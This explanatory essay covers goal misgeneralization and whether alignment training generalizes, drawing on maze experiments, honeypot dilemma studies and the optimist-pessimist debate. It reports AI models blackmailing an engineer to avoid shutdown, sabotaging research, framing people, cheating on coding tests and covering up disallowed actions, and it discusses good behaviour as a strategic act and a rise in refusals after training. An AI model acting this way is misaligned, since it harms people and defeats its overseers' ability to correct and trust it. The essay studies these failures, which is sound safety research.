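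Instead of adding varied levels at random, a training method can look for the ones that expose a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of the cheese maze to test this approach. The regret of a policy π on a level ℓ is how far its score V falls short of the best possible score V*:

regret(π, ℓ) = V*(ℓ) − V(π, ℓ).

Minimax training is designed to minimize the largest regret. A policy that always heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but a lot when it isn't, so levels where the cheese is elsewhere count heavily even if they are rare.

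In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so it could not succeed by always going to the same place. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same preference for color in small 5×5 mazes without dead ends. It also points out that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence of either skill or a particular goal.

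Whether the agent was wrong to choose the yellow gem depends on what the designer intended. If the goal was "yellow things", the agent generalized correctly. The training data fit that goal and the alternative equally well, and the agent's behavior can't show which one the designer intended.

In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent routinely collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent had learned to collect keys as a means to a reward, and it kept collecting them even when it had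 more than it could use.

### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

An agent that ends up in the wrong place may be pursuing a different goal or just wandering. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by comparing two explanations of a path. One says that the path came from an agent heading for some square, without specifying which. The other says that it came from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in the next cell. If the two explanations give the path probabilities p_agt and p_dev, and start out equally likely, then

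p(agent | path) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

The researchers tested the method on simulated paths through a 20×20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old position scored above 0.999, as high as paths to the true goal. Paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route scored 0.07. The method therefore detects pursuit of a goal even when the goal is wrong, at least on paths the researchers constructed to fit these descriptions. It quickly becomes impractical outside small grids, because using it requires listing the possible goals and calculating how probable each path is under every one.

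The agents in these games were all small networks that learned everything from pixels and points. They had no concept of a coin before training, whereas a language model has many concepts before anyone trains it to behave well. The researchers also designed each game so that an agent could learn a substitute goal. The experiments show that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, but they don't measure how often this happens in language models.

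### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied OpenAI's text-only model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and stated the goal, so the study measured how consistently the model pursued a goal it had been given. The researchers compared its moves with the best moves, which they computed with the A* algorithm.

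The model chose the optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids. Walls had a larger effect than grid size. The model made no mistakes on open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a habit such as "go right".

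The model did sometimes pursue keys it didn't need. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those were toward the key. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with goals because collecting keys is common in games. Training on text may have taught this model to collect keys, whereas the agent in the key-and-chest game learned to do so through rewards.

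A wrong move can also come from a wrong belief. If the goal is to the right but the model represents it as straight below, moving down is a sensible way to pursue it. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each cell from the model's activations just before it started reasoning. A nonlinear probe got about 70% of cells right. In the resulting maps, the agent and the goal were each smeared over several neighboring cells and many walls were missing, but the decoded positions were on average within about two steps of the true ones.

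They then calculated the best move on each decoded map and compared it with what the model did.

| Wall density (0 is open, 1 is a maze) | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
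| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On grids with few walls, when an agent appears to pursue the wrong goal, it usually seems to be acting on an inaccurate internal map instead. The evidence for this is weaker on dense grids, where the decoded maps omit the walls that matter most. Some wrong moves would also match the map by chance, since there are only four possible moves.

The middle columns show that, at most densities, the model's moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map, so the model must have had information that the probe missed. Some errors in the maps may therefore come from the probe rather than the model. Arghal and colleagues also did not alter the activations, so they have not shown that the model uses these maps to choose its moves.

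A second kind of probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Before reasoning, it got the first move right 40.3% of the time and the first four moves right 13% of the time. After reasoning, first-move accuracy rose to 53.9% and four-move accuracy fell to 9%, so reasoning made the next move easier to read from the activations but the longer plan harder. Random guessing would get four moves right 0.4% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction, and a probe could beat it by repeating one likely move.

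### Training a model on dilemmas

The prompt supplied the goal on the grids, but developers also want models to keep certain values whatever goal they are given. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training would stop this. They used honeypots, scenarios in which a model can reach its goal unethically by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

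They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of written examples and measured how often it took the bait, averaged over the three tests.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | — | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI declines the unethical option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
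| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

The second row is surprising because every example showed an AI declining an offer much like the ones in the test. The model learned little from examples that showed only the correct behavior. Examples in which the AI also explained its choice worked far better.

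The advice examples were the least like the test. In these conversations, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI, which had no tools, gave thoughtful advice. In the tests, the model faced the dilemma itself and had to act on its own, using tools. What it learned from the advice examples carried over to a new format and role, though the subject was still ethics and everything was still text.

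Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a much wider range of misbehavior, and it showed an important difference between these methods that the test scores did not. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on the audit, even in the larger version that had brought the honeypot score down to 1%. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots before its release, shows a similar pattern. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Those two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

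A honeypot score is like a CoinRun score on levels with the coin at the end. A model that has learned "decline when a story looks like this" and one that has learned "don't harm people to get your way" can both get a perfect score.

### Stories, names and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude misbehaved in the original tests mainly because its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats, had not covered such situations. When the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how AIs behave in such stories. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a different name. Its good behavior depended partly on the name Claude, which was a cue like the right-hand side of the screen.

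To change what the model fell back on, the researchers trained it on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of the stories to portray good mental health, but any stories about kind AIs might work.

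In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the harmful requests in ordinary training conversations the same but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Scores on the honeypots then improved faster during training. The effect was small, but it resembles the effect of moving a few coins. Before the change, the model earned the same reward whether it had learned to refuse harm in general or only in plain chats.

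### Evidence that points both ways

Training against a test can improve a model's behavior outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. For each problem, they searched for training methods that would improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

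Using several benchmarks probably helped, since a shortcut that works on one may fail on another. The follow-up tests also measured the same problem that the training had targeted. Reducing deception in new conversations is an easier test for a method than reducing misbehavior in general, which the audit in *Teaching Claude Why* measured.

Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's remark about generalization is a general judgment, given without a rate. It is compatible with the results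 from May, which focused on the methods that worked best and in which the most obvious method generalized badly.

### What ties a goal to a concept

An agent's goal seems to become tied to a cue when the cue accompanies the intended goal throughout training and is easier to learn. Such cues include the right-hand side of a level, the corner of a maze and the format of a plain chat. More examples of the same kind don't help, because they fit both the intended goal and the one tied to the cue. The agent needs training examples that separate the cue from the intended goal, and in CoinRun a small number was enough. Designers can add these only after noticing the cue, which is easy in a game with one coin but much harder in a million conversations with many regularities.

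Explanations may help because they rule out many of the cues a model could learn to follow at once. A transcript in which an AI declines to sabotage a rival is consistent with a rule about sabotage, a rule about rivals or a general commitment to honesty. If the AI adds that it won't deceive the people it works for, fewer of these remain plausible. This works only if the model already has a concept of deception, which text training provides and the CoinRun agent lacked.

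Earlier training can also determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behavior, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the documents. The examples were consistent with either value, just as the training levels in CoinRun were consistent with either goal.

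Emergent misalignment shows, however, that narrow examples can have broad effects. It is also still uncertain whether the explanations made the advice data work. The researchers had Claude revise each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. But the revision could have changed the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. A cleaner test would train two models on the same revised advice, with the reasons removed for one of them, and compare the two on the wider audit.

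## Whether transferred concepts imply transferred goals

Explaining good behavior to a model may work better than only demonstrating it, because the model has already learned concepts such as deception from text. Many concepts learned from text also work on pictures and sounds. This gives some reason to hope that a goal built on such a concept will work wherever the concept does.

### The argument step by step

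1. Models trained on text acquire concepts that work in unfamiliar formats.
2. Human values are among the concepts they acquire.
3. Training can attach a model's behavior to those concepts.
4. Good behavior should therefore reach unfamiliar settings.

Several people hold parts of this argument, but none of the main writers on either side states the whole argument. Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge on a shared model of reality, which is a general form of the first step, but their hypothesis is about representations, not goals.

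In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for the second step on the grounds that people discuss values constantly, so a model learns them almost as a by-product of learning to predict text. As the title suggests, Millidge also accepts a version of the conclusion, but admits not fully understanding how to instill values in an agent, which is the third step.

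Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, accepts the second and third steps. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope writes that AIs will presumably have a concept of human values during training, and that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, works directly on a model's values and thinking. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also expects alignment to generalize fairly well, but for a different reason. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs.

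A reader's comment on Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) comes closest to the whole argument. The reader argues that concepts generalize further than raw sensory signals, so alignment will generalize relatively well when concepts govern behavior.

The third step is that training can attach behavior to a concept, but the conclusion requires that it did. In CoinRun, training could produce an agent that went for the coin, but training on the original levels produced one that moved to the right.

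### Natural abstractions

The idea of natural abstractions, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, supports the first step and part of the second. Let X be the full state of some part of the world, such as the position and speed of every molecule in a hot-air balloon, and let Y be something farther away that depends on it, such as how high the basket rises. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if it retains everything in X that helps to predict Y:

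P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

For the balloon, f(X) is little more than temperature, pressure and volume. Any learner that has to predict how such objects behave with limited memory will benefit from the same summary, whatever its senses. If most useful concepts are like this, text-only models and people should learn many of the same ones.

Human values are less clearly a natural abstraction than temperature is. Temperature is useful to almost anything that makes predictions, while fairness is useful mainly for predicting people. But a language model's training consists largely of predicting people, so the model probably learns about fairness.

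A text-only model may learn several versions of the concept of human approval. What people approve of, what they say they approve of, and what they would approve of if they knew all the facts are different, and a good predictor of text needs to represent all three. They agree in most everyday cases, so training that rewards good behavior only in those cases doesn't determine which version the behavior follows.

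### Judging and doing

Millidge mainly argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to score answers, and those scores are used to train the main model. Millidge points out that this reward model is often just a small addition to a language model, so judging must be fairly easy once the language model has learned about the world. An AI can also be conservative about values by treating anything it is unsure about as bad.

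These are good reasons to expect a model to know what people want, including in situations where nobody yet knows how to get it. They are much weaker evidence about what the model will do, because a model can know what people want without having the same goals.

The best reply is that the reward model trains the main model, so if it judges unfamiliar cases well, it can teach the main model to behave well in them too. This works as long as the main model doesn't find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Millidge acknowledges that such answers exist and that a model could find them by optimizing directly against the reward model without restraint. The comparison with proofs also makes evaluation look too easy, because checking a proof means following a list of steps, while judging a plan requires predicting its consequences, which can be as hard as making the plan.

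### What evolution shows

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite view. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) says that capabilities generalize better than alignment does, and calls this one of the central challenges of alignment. Soares expects that an AI will at some point become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, and that its good behavior will not keep up.

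Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of a creature's genes reach later generations, counting those it helps relatives to pass on. It produced people who enjoyed sex and sweet food, which raised fitness at the time. When people became capable enough to invent condoms and ice cream, they kept pursuing these pleasures, largely without increasing their fitness.

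Pope answers this well by pointing out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have given them a desire for it. It could only give them rewards for things like sugar. A language model, by contrast, can have a concept of what people value before anyone trains it to behave well. Pope adds that each person learns from scratch, so a modern child is a new learner with different experiences from an ancient child's, not a trained system deployed in a new environment. People like ice cream because eating it is rewarding, so the lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding bad actions.

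*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that explaining how something happened doesn't stop it from being evidence. If it did, we would have to throw out most historical comparisons. This is fair, but a comparison is weaker when the cause of the original failure is missing from the new case, as an important cause is here.

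People now understand genetic fitness and still don't pursue it. As Byrnes notes, men are not offering their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. So someone can have a concept without the matching goal. But selection has had almost no time to act on people who have the concept, so we can't conclude from this example that training fails to connect the two.

### Reality corrects beliefs

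Yudkowsky and Soares's other argument does not depend on evolution. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Byrnes quotes at length, Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" at a wrong belief, because it leads to wrong predictions. A goal that produces the right behavior in training but the wrong behavior elsewhere gets no comparable feedback.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, illustrates the difference with two flaws. In the first, a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2. When it uses such an answer to model a suspension bridge, the results make no sense, so it looks for the error and fixes it. In the second, a model has learned to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it, because human raters happened to reward both. It may notice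 this about itself, but no calculation will fail because of it, so whether the model tries to change depends on the goals it already has.

The essay makes the same comparison with people. Someone whose heart races during a math test will try to calm down, because the racing gets in the way of a goal, but few people try to correct a desire for sex that no longer leads to children.

It also argues that capability is a much broader target for training. Almost any task, even a badly designed one, teaches some general skill, but a badly designed task for teaching honesty may teach something else.

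Human text may provide some of the missing correction by improving the model's knowledge of human values, which is the second step of the argument, but this doesn't make the model act on them. For example, a model that believed people enjoy being deceived would predict novels and complaint letters badly, and training would fix the belief.

A better reply is that a model's goals can include having its goals corrected. A model that wants to do what its developers meant can ask them, and it has a reason to change its other goals when they object. The essay responds that developers must first instill this desire, and cleanly enough that it dominates the model's decisions. How cleanly is an open question, but perhaps a rough version is enough to start with if the model mostly wants correction and people keep correcting it.

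### Knowing values and holding them

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), by Zack M. Davis, presents the dispute as a dialogue between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist. Simplicia shows a chat in which GPT-4 agrees to let its developers shut it down. Doomimir objects that "the genie knows, but doesn't care," and says nobody ever doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values.

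Doomimir compares the model to a captured alien forced to act in a play. The alien can learn to play an obedient character perfectly, but her performance doesn't reveal whether she plans to rebel afterward. Simplicia replies that the alien had her own goals before she learned her lines, while nobody has shown that a language model has any goals hidden behind its characters. A reader commenting on the dialogue adds that the comparison assumes a second agent inside GPT-4 with goals of its own.

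Another comment on the dialogue objects that nobody in the chat tries to shut the AI down. The user only types a sentence about doing so, and agreeing to that sentence is different from allowing the shutdown. Simplicia had partly anticipated this by noting that developers could connect the model's output to a command line, so that its agreement would shut it off. That would test whether the model allows the shutdown, but only in a system where agreeing triggers the shutdown.

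The best evidence that Davis's Simplicia gives comes from a small network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 59). The network trained on 80% of the 59² = 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers. About 696 pairs were left out, so roughly 59⁶⁹⁶ ≈ 10¹²³² different functions fit the training data. The network still learned a method that was also right on those pairs. Simplicia concludes that counting the ways to go wrong is a poor guide to what training produces.

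The example does defeat the counting argument. However, in modular addition no other simple rule fits the training examples, whereas in CoinRun "go right" fit every training level and was probably easier to learn than "reach the coin". Whether training a model to be honest is more like addition or CoinRun depends on whether some simpler rule fits the same examples. In a discussion of Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), one contributor imagines penalizing an AI for a lie it told because a human would have lied. The AI might learn to be honest, but it might instead learn to be honest only where a human would lie, or learn something stranger.

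### A small Bayesian example

In a later dialogue by Davis, *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia cites steady progress in getting machines to behave like people. One reader objected that Simplicia never explains why this progress should make Doomimir less pessimistic. The same objection applies to cross-modal transfer, and it can be stated precisely using Bayes' rule.

Let C be the hypothesis that training tied a model's good behavior to a concept, such as harm, and let Q be the hypothesis that it tied the behavior to a cue, such as certain words in a request. Let S be the observation that the model's skills also work on pictures. Then

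P(C | S) / P(Q | S) = (P(C) / P(Q)) × (P(S | C) / P(S | Q)).

For illustration, suppose that C has probability 0.4 and Q has probability 0.6, and that skills would transfer with probability 0.9 in either case. After we observe transfer, the odds of C against Q are (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.9) ≈ 0.67, the same as before, so the probability of C is still 0.4. Seeing more skills of the same kind transfer wouldn't change it either.

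| Observation | Probability if behavior follows the concept | Probability if it follows a cue | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skill works on pictures, equally likely either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| A skill works on pictures, likelier if behavior follows the concept | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| The model refuses a harmful request that lacks the usual cue | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

The second row is the best objection to the example. The same training procedure shapes skills and goals, and if it tends to find general rules for one, perhaps it tends to do so for the other. Skill transfer would then be some evidence about goals. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the two are linked, and CoinRun showed that skills can transfer when the intended goal does not transfer at all. But the CoinRun agent had no concept of a coin before training, so it is a poor guide to how often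 this happens in language models.

Transfer can also matter indirectly, because a goal cannot attach to a concept that the model lacks. Suppose we assign a probability of 0.5 to the model having a concept of harm that works on pictures. If it has the concept, the probability that training ties its behavior to that concept is 0.4, and otherwise it is 0. The probability of C therefore starts at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

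The model then passes a test of recognizing harm in pictures. It would pass with a probability of 0.9 if it had the concept and 0.1 if it didn't, so the probability that it has the concept rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the probability of C rises to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Further tests of recognition can never raise it above 0.4, the value it would have if we were certain about the concept.

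Someone who doubted that text could teach concepts usable outside text could reasonably have become more hopeful after seeing the early drawings by text-trained models. But the drawings should not have made Doomimir more hopeful, since he granted from the start that an AI would understand what people want.

### Evidence on attaching behavior to concepts

The third row of the table requires tests in which the familiar cue is missing. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran a good test of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health and rewarded answers for traits such as honesty and caution. They then compared this model with one trained on ordinary data using the same amount of compute.

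The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. On coding problems that can't be solved without cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Health conversations don't teach a model to avoid cheating on coding problems, so a rule tied to medical wording can't explain this improvement.

Another experiment used conversations on many subjects. The model improved significantly on 7 of 10 tests when researchers rewarded beneficial traits, but on none when they rewarded general helpfulness in the same conversations. The improvement therefore came from what the researchers rewarded, not from exposure to the subject matter.

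Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share an underlying tendency with the training, such as honesty. This overlap would support the hopeful argument, since it is what we would expect if the model had attached its behavior to a concept. The model also refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9% compared with 13.2%), but it still scored higher on nearly all of them excluding refusals. One test covered multimodal deception, but most of the evidence is about new subjects and tasks in text.

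Training a model on documents about how AIs behave can have very little effect on its own behavior in other settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared two copies of a model, one trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and the other on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly. Both copies were then trained to reason, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the first copy behaved better, as expected. On most tests in ordinary chats, the two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a copy trained without such documents. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

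One of the exceptions was blackmail, where the copy trained on good examples behaved better. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced blackmail, using stories about good AIs and documents about Claude's constitution. So the two results are compatible, but the second experiment is a reason not to assume that a model will adopt a value because it has read a lot about it.

### Supervision and autonomy

Part of the dispute comes from the word "further", which the three sides use for different claims that could all be true at once. Millidge means that an AI can judge outcomes it cannot yet produce. Pope means that training methods keep working on more capable models. Soares and Yudkowsky mean that an AI's goals will not hold once its abilities give it new options.

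Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, tries to reconcile the sides by asking how independently the AI works. People expand their knowledge by repeatedly generating ideas, selecting those that make sense, and building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In early 2025, Byrnes wrote that no publicly available AI did all of this to a significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures, but a computer can check mathematical proofs, and no such checker exists for business or moral philosophy.

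As long as people do the selecting, Millidge's argument works well. Most people can't make a super-plague but are firmly against anyone making one, and an AI can learn this preference long before it could make one itself. If the AI finds a new option, people can say what they think of it.

An AI that runs the whole loop keeps changing its own situation. Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs humans with sensible drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and then leaves them alone until today. Humans still have those drives, but Ev would hardly have expected video games or weight-loss drugs.

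Byrnes considers three hopes. The first is that people will stay involved at every step. People used AI this way at the time, but that may not last. The second is that an AI will use its inventiveness only on its assigned task, and not to find new ways of satisfying its own drives. Byrnes thinks this is neither safe by default nor doomed, but adds that an obedient AI would not stop people from doing dangerous things themselves. The third is that developers can do better than Ev by engineering an AI's motives directly. Byrnes leans toward pessimism because nobody has fixed learned concepts as permanent goals and observed the results.

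A reader replied that developers give models a far more detailed account of human values than Ev gave humans, and that gradual progress lets developers learn from each generation of models. Byrnes answered that experience with AIs that don't run the loop can't settle what happens when they do. That is true, but gradual progress would still help if models gain autonomy gradually, because developers could then observe whether models keep their goals as they make more decisions alone.

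Changing the modality is a much milder test than the one Byrnes has in mind, because an invention can create a situation that no training text described.

### What each side should predict

Suppose developers train a model in text to respect people's privacy and then give it a camera. Someone points the camera at letters on a neighbor's table and asks the model to read them aloud. The hopeful argument, the worry about cues and the story of the alien actress lead to different predictions about what the model will do.

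| | Behavior tied to the concept | Behavior tied to a cue | Good behavior as a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model tell that the letters are private? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it decline to read them? | Usually | Mainly if the request resembles its training examples | Yes, while declining serves its other goals |
| What happens as its vision improves? | It declines more reliably | It reads the letters more accurately | Nothing visible, until misbehaving pays |
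| What do a few training examples with the camera change? | Its behavior in many privacy cases | Its behavior in similar requests | Its behavior where it expects checks |

Most cross-modal experiments measure something like the first row, which can't distinguish between the views. The second and third rows can distinguish between the first two views, and current models give mixed results. Some refuse harmful requests in pictures, while others write out reasons to refuse and then comply.

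Soares's prediction concerns much more capable systems, so such failures don't confirm it and successes don't refute it, which makes it hard to test in advance. Simplicia presses Doomimir on when the good behavior will break down and in what kinds of systems. Byrnes's answer, that the danger begins when an AI generates and selects its own new options, is more useful because developers can at least look for that change. They could give the camera-equipped model a long task, let it devise its own methods, and check whether it still protects the neighbor's privacy when one of those methods would get around the rule.

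Behavior alone can't rule out that a model is only acting as if it has a goal, but looking inside the model might help. According to a summary of AI safety researcher Owain Evans's work on "persona vectors" in Qureshi's interview with him, traits such as sycophancy have internal representations that researchers can monitor and turn up or down. This gives researchers some control over behavior but doesn't reveal everything the model associates with a trait. If a representation found in text also controlled the model's behavior when it received camera input, that would be better evidence of a shared goal than the model recognizing any number of letters.
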